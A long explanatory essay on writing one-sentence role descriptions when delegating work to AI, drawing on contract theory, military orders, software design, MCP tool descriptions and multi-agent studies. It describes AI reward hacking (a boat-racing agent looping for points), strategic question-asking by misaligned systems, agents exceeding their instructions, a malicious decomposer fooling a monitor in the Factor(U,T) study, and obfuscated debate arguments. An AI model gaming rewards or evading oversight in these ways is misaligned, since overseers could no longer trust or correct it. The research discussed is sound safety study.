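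The theorem requires both sides to forecast the probabilities of their payoffs and to see afterwards what happened. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or else be risk-averse. A further condition, welfare neutrality, is that the best contract must leave each side equally well off in all situations that are equivalent in terms of both sides' preferences. Maskin and Tirole point out that the standard economic model of delegation breaks this condition. In that model, an employer who can't observe a worker's effort pays according to profit, so the worker earns different amounts in situations that count as equivalent.

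Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model in which renegotiation keeps contracts incomplete. The fine for a false challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the buyer would profit by making a valid challenge fail. But both sides would rather split the money than give it away. Maskin answered that a gamble could replace the fine if the parties dislike risk. Hart later admitted that he wasn't comfortable with the assumptions his side needed. He also objected, more practically, that 18 years after the theorem appeared, he knew of nobody who had used such a procedure. He concluded that people aren't fully rational, and Maskin had already conceded that forecasting future payoffs may be too much to expect of them.

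A housing office that delegates to an AI is even further from meeting the conditions. Software can't pay a fine, and the applicant, who suffers most from a bad letter, has no part in the agreement. But one of the theorem's ideas is useful here. People who can't state in advance what should happen can still agree on how to settle it when the time comes.

### The box carrier and the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this theory to AI systems that learn from a reward function, a formula that scores each action and its result. OpenAI rewarded one such system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. The paper compares a reward function to a contract and calls errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers, like people drafting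 contracts, can't think of everything, and some of what they care about is too hard to express.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't account for vases. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to consult these outside norms, and that designers couldn't write the norms down because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, for example, breaking the vase is acceptable unless the patients consider it sacred.

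Today's language models have picked up many implied terms from human writing. Nobody has to tell the housing office's AI not to insult applicants. It is much less likely to know customs that the office has never written down, such as phoning a recently bereaved person before sending them bad news.

### How well short statements carry intent

Armies have long given brief instructions to people who will face situations nobody foresaw. US Army orders contain a statement of the commander's intent, which is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested how well this works. Four battalion commanders wrote orders for a defensive battle, and four company commanders in each battalion planned their own part.

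The researchers then gave every company commander two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's wider aims. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described the response they expected and then judged their subordinates' decisions.

The battalion commanders found that the company commanders' decisions matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53 percent. The researchers discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had reached the expected decision only by misreading the information. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. That left 11, or 34 percent.

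*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) argues that the study measured agreement with the commander's own solution, which is narrower than his intent. Some armies use a statement of intent to lead subordinates to a particular plan, while others use it to set a boundary within which subordinates may choose. By the boundary standard, the three decisions along the right lines should count as matches, bringing the total to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Nobody checked whether some of the 15 mismatches might also count.

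The researchers didn't compare the statements with longer ones, so the study doesn't show that they failed because they were short. Company commanders who made unexpected decisions generally hadn't referred to the statement of intent. Some also disagreed with their superiors about what terms such as "delay" meant. A role sentence could fail in both ways, although it describes a system and a statement of intent gives instructions. A role sentence is also a boundary in Stewart's sense. "Drafts the decision letter" allows thousands of different letters, so the managers shouldn't fault the AI for not writing the one they had in mind.

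The content of the statements matters too. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 of them from army exercises, and Stewart reports that only eight explained the higher-level goals. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which the orders already set out elsewhere. Klein thought this might be because the exercises had no higher headquarters. But Shattuck describes a brigade commander who wrote a long statement that was mostly about method. When a subordinate asked what his unit's mission was, the commander told him in a couple of sentences that if he failed, another unit wouldn't get through. Shattuck thought the spoken answer was arguably much clearer.

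The five-part role sentence doesn't include a purpose either. If the caseworker's notes contradict each other, "drafts the letter from the notes" won't help the AI decide what to do. Adding "so that the applicant understands the decision and can challenge it" would at least make clear that the AI shouldn't use smooth writing to hide the contradiction.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Chenyang Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle developers' instructions that omit requirements users care about. The models guessed the missing requirements about 41 percent of the time. But incomplete instructions were twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. An office might therefore not notice a gap in its instructions until its supplier updates the software.

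Accounts from people who use agents suggest which omissions they mind. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. They used an AI model to label what each user cared about, which part of the agent this involved, and whether the user got it. Users' concerns clustered around the conditions they had set for the agent, such as what it cost, what it could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask. The posts were least positive about tracking costs and other resources, where users got what they wanted only 35 percent of the time.

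People who post on Reddit about an open-source agent aren't typical office managers, and some of the labels are wrong. Still, few people would think to mention cost or access when describing an AI's role in one sentence. For example, "The AI sorts my email" could be accurate even if the sorting leaves the user with a large bill.

### Writing more

A longer document can cover what one sentence leaves out. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* gives a six-part template for one, called the Agentic Delegation Policy, and also proposes criteria for deciding whether to build an agent at all. The paper's main example is an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating AI divides the work among three others, which check medication, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft instructions for the patient.

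| Part of the policy | What it settles | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goal, measures of success, when to stop | Resolve or escalate every medication discrepancy; stop if chart data are still missing after two hours |
| Authority | What the agent may do, propose or never do | May compare medication lists but never sign a discharge order |
| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, what to keep and for how long | Delete the patient's details when the episode of care ends |
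| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Take unresolved conflicts between the AIs to a clinician |
| Assurance | Monitoring and testing | Log every access to patient data; test whether malicious text in the notes can hijack the agent |
| Evolution | What to do when the model, tools or rules change | Retest all limits and escalation rules, and get clinical approval |

The authority section sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and look up appointments without review. The advisory tier covers actions it may propose but not carry out until a person approves, including the discharge instructions it drafts for a clinician. In the prohibited tier, it may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders, even if instructed to.

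The tiers are more precise than a verb such as "coordinates", which could cover all of these actions. But the policy is still a proposal. The work so far consists of consultations with two senior practitioners and examples worked through on paper, and testing on real systems is the proposed next step. The hospital example also leaves at least one difficult choice open, since the agent must escalate a conflict after "N attempts" and nobody has chosen N.

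Even a very detailed document can miss what matters most. Hart describes American private prison contracts that cover food, hygiene, health care, work, education and recreation. He and two colleagues argued that these contracts were still significantly incomplete on the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company could therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Similarly, a housing office might specify the length, reading level and deadline of every letter but be unable to specify that the letter be kind.

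Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that rewarding only what is easy to measure can worsen the work that is hard to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Economists have shown that it can be better to leave the measurable work out of the contract or reward it only weakly.

AI models also follow long lists of instructions less reliably. Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, told 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 particular keywords. When the list had all 500, the best model included 68 percent of them. Newer models probably do better, and few offices would give an AI 500 such rules. But Yang and colleagues found that adding requirements to more realistic instructions didn't reliably improve results, partly because the requirements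 competed with one another. Some limits are safer to set outside the instructions, for example by giving the letter-drafting AI no permission to send email rather than relying on it to follow a rule against sending.

### Stopping to ask

An AI that asks when its instructions don't cover a case gives the decision back to a person. The delegator then doesn't have to foresee every case, but does have to say when the AI should ask. The Agentic Delegation Policy requires teams to set a maximum number of attempts, a deadline and a level of uncertainty at which the agent gives up control. It treats "keep trying" as a decision too, and attributes runaway behaviour partly to teams that never made that decision.

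The weakness of this approach is that the AI must first notice the gap. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents descriptions of software problems with important details missing. In one version of the test, the agents could question a simulated user who had the full description. By asking, they obtained much of the missing information and solved more problems. But the models had difficulty telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. These were models from early 2025, and current ones may be better at this. An office can test this by slipping a few contradictory notes into a trial run.

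The number of questions an AI asks is a poor measure of whether it asks well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a hypothetical system that acts strategically because its goals differ from its designer's. Such a system could ask often about matters where it and its designer already agree, and act without asking where they disagree. A less capable system might do much the same by accident, for example by asking whether a letter should begin "Dear Mrs Ahmed" and then guessing her income.

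Questions also take up the time that delegation was supposed to save. If the AI asks about every letter, the caseworker might as well write the letters herself. The AI should ask more readily when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The role sentence can include the most important trigger for asking, as "passes all others to a caseworker" does, but it rarely has room for a second.

### Relying on the agent's judgement

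People usually use their judgement to fill gaps in their instructions. Stewart tells of a Prussian major who excused a tactical error by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would "know when not to obey".

Anthropic takes a similar approach with its Claude models. It published a constitution for them in January 2026, which it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argues that they often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when a model applies them rigidly. If a business's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should consider what the business would most plausibly want. For example, an assistant for one software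 product can usually help a customer with a general coding question, because the business would probably be happy for it to help.

This is an attempt to supply the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI lacked. It also lets a role sentence stay short, since the AI can work out much of the rest. But a caseworker who uses bad judgement may lose her job, and she knows this when she decides. An AI has only what it learned in training, and agents have gone well beyond their instructions in documented cases. The constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims because training may have given Claude flawed values.

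Armies that rely on judgement put a lot of time and resources into training people for it, as Stewart stresses. He also quotes a general with long experience of multinational forces, who warned that using this style of command with people who don't really understand it is likely to produce chaos. A council that has just installed an AI has no such shared history with it, so it would be sensible to start with narrow permissions and widen them as staff see how the AI handles odd cases.

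Giving an AI more freedom to use its judgement also makes its behaviour harder to predict from one sentence about its role. "The AI responds to applicants as it thinks best" could be entirely honest, but a reader could predict almost nothing from it.

### The sentence as a heading

One way to keep the sentence useful is to treat it as the heading of a specification, never as a substitute for one. We can test this view on the hospital agent, whose role sentence might be "The AI compares each patient's medication records and drafts their discharge instructions, and a clinician checks them, signs the discharge and answers for it."

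The sentence captures the most important limits on the agent's authority and some of its purpose, but leaves out the other four parts of the policy. Someone who had only the sentence wouldn't know that the agent must delete patients' details, or that staff must retest the agent after an update. If nothing else were written down, whoever configured the software would make those decisions.

The sentence is still useful as a heading for the full policy. A nurse on a night shift won't read six sections of rules, but she can remember that the AI drafts and a clinician signs. If a patient tells her that the system has already sent him his instructions, she will know that something is wrong. The sentence is also a check on the policy. If the list of permissions lets the agent change medication orders, either the list or the sentence is mistaken, and the hospital should find out which before it switches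 the agent on. Nobody seems to have compared how staff work with and without such a heading, so the case for it rests on reasoning like this.

The sentence is sometimes nearly enough on its own. The Agentic Delegation Policy scales with risk and requires only basic limits for low-risk tools. If a caseworker actually reads and corrects every letter, she can deal with most gaps as they appear. Her office may need little more than the sentence, a software setting that stops the AI from sending anything, and a rule about who can see the notes. When an AI pays simple claims, nobody looks at each payment before the money leaves, so the office needs to write down what "clearly within the rules" means, how the AI should treat missing documents, and when it must stop.

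## Breaking work into parts that can each be described

A role that needs a long specification may be too big. The office can then split the work into smaller tasks, write a role sentence for each, and decide separately whether to give each one to an AI. Software designers have used a similar method since the 1970s.

### Describing a module in a sentence

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, wanted programs that were easier to fix and change. They advised programmers to build them from modules, named pieces of code that other parts of a program can call on, and to give each module a single function. To check this, the programmer should write a sentence describing the module's purpose and look for warning signs:

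- A comma, a second verb or a compound sentence probably means that the module does more than one thing.
- Words about time, such as "first", "then" and "after", suggest a series of steps.
- A verb without one specific object suggests a collection of similar jobs. "Edit all data" fails, while "edit source statement" may pass.
- Words such as "initialize" and "clean-up" suggest jobs that have little in common except when they happen.

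In software design, cohesion is how closely the pieces of a module belong together. Stevens and colleagues ranked it in six grades, from modules whose pieces have no meaningful relationship to modules whose pieces all serve one function. In the grades between, the pieces do similar jobs, run at the same time, use the same data or pass results along in sequence. Like a role sentence, the sentence describing a module should cover what it does and leave out how.

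A compound sentence can suggest a problem with a module but doesn't prove one, because anyone can describe a good module by listing its steps. A module fails only if no simpler sentence would describe it completely. "The AI drafts each applicant's decision letter from the caseworker's notes, and the caseworker corrects it" passes because the "and" separates the AI's job from the caseworker's.

The office's sentence about simple claims does worse. It uses two verbs for the AI's work, "pays applicants whose claims fall clearly within the rules" and "passes all others to a caseworker", but leaves out a third job, which is judging whether a claim is clear. If the managers split that job off, an AI can sort the claims and an ordinary program can make the payments. The managers will also know that they need to watch the sorting.

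Martin (2014), in *The Single Responsibility Principle*, turned cohesion into a rule that each module should have "one and only one reason to change". Programmers argued about what counted as a reason, and Martin answered that the reasons are people. In his example, one piece of code calculates employees' pay, reports their hours and saves their records. The heads of finance, operations and technology each care about one of these jobs, and a change made for finance could break the report operations needs.

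An AI that drafts decision letters and also flags suspected fraud would have the same weakness. The head of benefits might ask for gentler letters, and the new instructions could make the AI more lenient about fraud too. If the sentence describing a role has to name two people as responsible for the result, the role is therefore a good candidate for splitting.

### Whether single-purpose modules have fewer faults

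*Measuring Software Design* (Card, 1986) reports a study of 453 modules written for NASA's spacecraft software. Programmers marked whether each module handled input and output, logic and control, or calculation. Half of the modules that did only one of these had no faults, compared with 18 percent of those that did all three.

However, the programmers differed in skill. When Card accounted for who wrote each module, the correlation between cohesion and faults weakened from −0.35 to −0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. Good programmers tended to write single-purpose modules and also made fewer mistakes. *Criteria for software modularization*, another account of the 453 modules, calls cohesion a good criterion for fault rates, but Card's breakdown by programmer gives reason for caution. A study of role sentences could have the same problem, since managers who write clear ones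 may simply be careful managers.

Later evidence suggests a modest link between cohesion and reliability. *A tertiary study on links between source code metrics and external quality* (Iftikhar, Ali and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 earlier reviews and found that some measures of cohesion were good indicators of reliability, while others showed no consistent connection with it. *Do Internal Software Metrics Have Relationship with Fault-proneness and Change-proneness?* (2023) found only low to moderate correlations between faults and the measures it examined, although cohesion was among the better ones.

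These studies measured the code or asked programmers what it did, but didn't test whether anyone could describe a module in one sentence. Card's study avoided asking programmers to count a module's functions, because the answer depends on how finely a person divides the work. A manager might count "checks an application" as one job, while a caseworker might count it as six.

### Splitting a task step by step

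To decide what to delegate, a manager writes one sentence describing the AI's role in the whole task and checks where it fails. It may fail because it needs a second verb, its object is vague, it depends on a limit nobody can state, or two people would each have to answer for part of the result. The manager splits the task at that point and writes a new sentence for each piece. The process ends when every piece has a sentence that passes, or when no sentence works for a piece and it has to stay with a person.

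Suppose they begin with "The AI checks applications, works out who is entitled and writes to them." The sentence has three verbs, so they split it into three. "Checks applications" is still vague, and the caseworkers explain that it means looking for missing documents and comparing income with payslips. "Works out who is entitled" covers two jobs, doing the arithmetic and judging whether a tenancy is genuine, for example when an applicant rents from her brother. Nobody can state when the AI should stop and ask about a tenancy.

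| Part | Role sentence | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The AI lists the documents missing from each applicant's form, and the caseworker decides what to request and answers for it | AI |
| Income | The AI flags any mismatch between each applicant's form and payslips, and the caseworker resolves it and answers for the result | AI |
| Tenancy | None that passes | Caseworker |
| Award | The program calculates each applicant's benefit from figures the caseworker has confirmed, and the head of benefits answers for the sum | Ordinary software |
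| Letter | The AI drafts each applicant's decision letter from the caseworker's notes, and the caseworker corrects it, sends it and answers for it | AI |

The managers wanted an AI to handle applications from start to finish. They now have three smaller jobs for it and have found the one that needs an experienced person.

Dividing work wherever one stage ends and the next begins can be a mistake. Martin quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who warned in 1972 that starting from a flowchart is almost always wrong. Parnas proposed listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each its own module. In the housing office, the income limits might change every April. If the income check, the calculation and the letter each use a separate copy of the limits, somebody will eventually forget to update one.

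Stevens and colleagues suggest dividing a module until no piece of it would be useful on its own and a programmer can understand all of it at once. They prefer to divide too finely at first because the pieces are easy to recombine later. An office has more reason to stop early, since each extra part, such as a separate AI to write a letter's greeting, adds another hand-over between people and software.

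### Splitting until someone can check the result

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar procedure with a different stopping rule. Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator may hand over a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system keeps splitting the task until the available checks, such as automated software tests or mathematical proofs, can verify each piece.

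The benefit calculation passes both the one-sentence test and the contract-first rule. The letter passes only the one-sentence test, because no automatic check can establish whether a worried applicant will understand it, and splitting it into paragraphs wouldn't help. A caseworker can check it by reading it, but the contract-first rule is meant to avoid such costly and subjective checks.

Other tasks are easy to check but hard to describe. The office might ask an agent to get the nightly transfer of payment data working again. Staff will know by morning whether it succeeded, but they can't say in advance whether the agent will restart a server, change a password or delete a file. Tomašev and colleagues would catch this problem later, because they also require the final specification to define roles and resource limits, but a delegator who used only their stopping rule would miss it.

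They accept that below a certain "complexity floor", negotiating and verifying would take more effort than the task is worth, so short, predictable, low-stakes jobs can skip the procedure. A role sentence takes a few minutes to write, so it is practical for much smaller jobs.

### Bounded services and open-ended agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler based an argument about AI safety on bounded tasks. He argued that very capable AI could be a collection of services rather than a single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. People could combine the services to do almost anything, including developing better AI, without any service needing plans for the wider world.

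The main objection is that open-ended agents are more useful. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to act, and to choose what to learn and compute, will outperform systems that only advise, so people will keep turning tools into agents. For example, a trader who approves every order by hand will lose to a rival whose software places orders automatically.

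Branwen and Drexler were each partly right. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, as Branwen's argument would predict, but many of these agents pass parts of the job to sub-agents with narrow instructions, which is closer to Drexler's picture. The difficulty is the agent in charge, whose role sentence is something like "The AI works out what needs doing and gets it done," even though its sub-agents may have excellent ones.

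### Overseeing work in pieces

People who can't check a long piece of work as a whole may be able to check it one part at a time. The research organisation Ought studied this idea, which it called factored cognition. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), it gave participants short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Together they could identify some invalid arguments, because these contained an implausible step. But they often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought described the method as brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

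Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on a larger scale. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. People could judge most of this work without having read the book. But people who had read it gave only 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, roughly the average score for a human summary. A summary of chapter two can easily leave out a detail that matters only in chapter thirty. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but the same kind of omission can happen whenever separate workers handle separate parts.

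In *Factor(U,T)*, Edward Lue Chee Lip and colleagues (2025) had a powerful but possibly malicious model split programming tasks into smaller ones and write plain-language instructions for each. Weaker, trusted models then wrote the code. An AI monitor that saw only the instructions could barely tell malicious plans from honest ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A monitor that read complete solutions scored 0.96.

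The researchers were testing for deliberate sabotage, which few offices will face. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to approve a plan just because the description of each part sounds reasonable. In another arrangement, a trusted model split the work and the monitor read the code written for each piece, and the score was again 0.96. A delegator who lets an AI divide up the work should therefore check what each part produces as well as its role sentence.

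Checking each part can still fail if nobody can find the faulty one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge. Debate is a proposed way to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems argue opposite sides and break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. This should favour honesty, because a false conclusion needs at least one false step and the honest side can point to it.

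Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, which didn't help the judge because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and no longer has to locate the flaw.

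They proved that an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn it. A long series of steps in which every step is essential could violate that assumption, and many office procedures have this form.

### Teams of agents

Systems that divide work among several AI agents give some idea of how much clear roles help in practice. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records from several such systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. A little over 40 percent of the failures fell into a category covering specification and system design. That category also includes repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, so the figure doesn't show that the roles were badly written. Agents disobeyed their assigned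 roles in under 2 percent of the failures.

The researchers also tried to fix ChatDev, a system whose agents act out the jobs in a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25 to 34 percent, a gain of just three tasks. Changing how the agents passed work to one another raised the rate to 41 percent. The number of tasks was small, but both changes seem to have helped.

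Dividing the work can also make it harder to tell what went wrong. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested automated ways to trace failures in teams of agents. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for finding the decisive step. A manager may know what each agent was meant to do and still not know which one caused a failure.

Whether splitting helps depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams. On financial analysis, which divides into fairly independent pieces, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. The office's document check and income check could easily run separately. Splitting the letter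 between one AI for the facts and another for the tone would be riskier.

### Choosing tools by their descriptions

Agents often choose a tool by reading a short description of it. Many connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that gives each tool a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. The agent's model normally doesn't have access to the tool's code. Studies of these descriptions are the closest thing to a large survey of role sentences, although the readers are machines and the descriptions can be longer than a sentence.

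Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, using an AI-based checker. They found that 9.93 percent didn't match. By their definition, a description is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

where Φ is what the tool does and Ψ is its side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The function has to match the description exactly. The side effects only have to be among those the description discloses, so a tool may have fewer than it admits to, but no extra ones.

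For example, a tool described as "search local files by name" might also search cloud storage or send the search terms to a remote server. A description like "process local files" is too vague for the code to match or contradict. The most common fault was overclaiming, where the description includes something the code can't do. Shi and colleagues point out that many mismatches could be innocent, because programmers change the code and forget to update the description. Most of the faulty tools came from a small share of the servers, the programs that offer the tools.

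The definition would also work for role sentences. If the office's AI drafts letters from notes and also keeps a copy of every note on the supplier's computers, a sentence saying that it "drafts letters from notes" uses the right verb but leaves out a side effect that applicants would care about.

Other studies applied a stricter standard and found many more faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers. Of these, 73 percent had repeated tool names, 3,449 had wrong explanations of inputs, and 3,093 had no description of what the tool returns. They blame a habit of writing the code first and the description last. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, assessed 856 tools. According to a summary on the MCP Playground blog, 97.1 percent of the descriptions had at least one defect, and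 56 percent did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

These figures suggest that people write poor descriptions when nobody checks them, even when software relies on the descriptions. They don't mean that nearly every tool is misleading, because a repeated name is a much smaller fault than a hidden side effect.

Good descriptions have practical benefits. When Wang and colleagues had models choose among equivalent servers, the models picked the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. In Hasan and colleagues' study, fuller descriptions raised the rate of completed tasks by a median of 5.85 percentage points, according to the blog, which also warns that simply making descriptions longer can backfire.

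But models can also be swayed by persuasive descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over its competitors. An agent that chooses its own helpers by their descriptions therefore needs a person or another program to check that the descriptions are true.

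### What happens between the parts

Suppose a job has 20 steps, one sentence accurately describes the AI's role in each, and each step works 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that every step works is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about one job in three goes wrong even though each step looks reliable.

Checks can recover most of this loss. If the office catches and corrects nine in ten errors as they happen, each step is 99.8 percent reliable and the whole job succeeds 96 percent of the time. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. They gave AI models one move at a time, chose each move by a vote among repeated attempts, and completed the puzzle without an error. Voting works less well when the attempts share the same mistake, and few office jobs have steps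 as simple as moving a disc.

Splitting work also creates links between parts that no part's sentence describes. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n parts, so the office's five parts have ten. Stevens and colleagues count each pair in both directions, because either part can disrupt the other, which makes twenty. They multiply that number by the number of shared items if the parts share data. Five parts using a case file with 30 entries would have 600 possible paths for an error or a change to spread.

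For example, suppose an applicant has two jobs but sends payslips for only one. The document check finds a payslip and reports nothing missing. The income check compares that payslip with the matching entry on the form and finds no mismatch. The caseworker sees two clean results and confirms the figures, and the program calculates the wrong award. Each part did what its role sentence describes, but nobody was assigned to check whether the applicant should have sent more payslips.

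The count exaggerates the danger because most possible links never cause trouble. Card found that 12 percent of modules that called more than seven others were free of faults, compared with 42 percent of those that called just one. But modules that shared a common pool of data had no more faults than modules that passed data to each other directly. The managers can reasonably concentrate on the hand-overs the work actually uses.

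Hand-overs between agents are easier to get right when one team designs both agents. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a group of agents whose designers made sure that the web-browsing agent could pass downloaded files to the coding agent. The paper predicts that agents from different companies will meet increasingly often, and raises the question of whether they will cooperate or interfere with each other.

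Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine such a meeting in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. A tenant asks her AI assistant to secure a flat. It may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents the application requires. She will lose the deposit if the application isn't completed. The assistant pays the deposit, then turns to the letting agency's AI agent to handle the documents. That agent demands her complete bank history and biometric identification, perhaps because of an outdated permission or a malicious instruction. A security monitor detects the excessive request and correctly stops the process. The tenant loses her deposit and gets a generic error message.

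The assistant and the monitor would each be easy to describe in an honest sentence. The assistant pays the deposit and sends the required documents, and the monitor blocks requests for anything more. Neither sentence covers what should happen to a half-finished application. A person in the assistant's position could have argued with the agency, asked for a manager, or checked whether the tenant would rather share the data than lose the money.

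Bhatia and Neuman propose that any permission with real-world effects should include instructions for undoing them, so that the next company's agent receives those instructions along with the task. They admit that this can't recover a forfeited deposit. In such cases, the system should warn the tenant before it stops and let her choose which loss to accept. That may not work if she is asleep. They also leave open who would be legally responsible for carrying out a remedy that involves both companies' agents.

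Longer chains of delegation make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI systems tend to comply with any request that doesn't break a clear rule. If one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned. The researchers want agents to stop and challenge requests that are allowed but ambiguous in context.

The delegator can reduce these risks by writing a sentence for the whole job as well as for each part. The tenant's might be "The assistant applies for the flat within the limits I set, and asks me before giving up on an application I've paid for." Writing that sentence would have shown that somebody needed to connect the monitor to the deposit. A sentence about the housing office's whole process would at least raise the question of who makes sure an applicant's income is complete.

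### When many sensible delegations add up

The same problem could arise across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people as creators and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist in another.

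Delegation decisions that are each sensible and honest can together lead to a result that no council chose and no role sentence described. Suppose every council in the country delegated its simple claims, each with a perfectly accurate role sentence. After ten years, few people might still know how to assess a claim, and the officials hearing appeals might depend on AI summaries of decisions that other AIs had made.

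One reply is that AI systems faithful to their users would help people notice the problem and organise against it. Voters could ask their assistants what they were losing and how to stop it. This is a reasonable hope, but it assumes people would still have enough power to act on the advice. Kulveit has compared some of these replies to a shell game, in which people trust the government to fix the economy and the voters to fix the government, without considering that all of them could weaken together.

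Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic than Kulveit in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they weren't replying to him. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, and a growing share of human work to be specifying and supervising what it does. If they are right, people will have time to notice a loss of influence and will keep many of the relevant skills. But a supervisor who approves hundreds of decisions a day may have very little influence. Kulveit's argument is mostly theoretical, so it is hard to say how likely such a loss of influence is.

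The one-sentence test can address a small part of this worry. Once a year, the council could write one sentence describing what all its AI systems do, taken together. If the honest sentence were "AI handles every housing-benefit claim up to the signature", councillors could decide whether they had meant to agree to that. Nobody is in a position to write such a sentence for a whole country.

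## Whether people describe the AI's role truthfully

A role sentence can have all five parts and still be false. The writer may not know what the AI does day to day, or she may know and prefer not to write it down. Experiments on cheating are relevant to the second case, because they suggest that people ask machines to be more dishonest when they don't have to say so explicitly.

### Cheating without saying so

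*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result, and earned the reported number in US cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while claiming ten sixes earned 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

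| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples, with no cheating, some cheating or constant cheating | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

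The first study had 597 participants. In the second, with 801, people in the three machine groups could report for themselves if they preferred. About half used the machine, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

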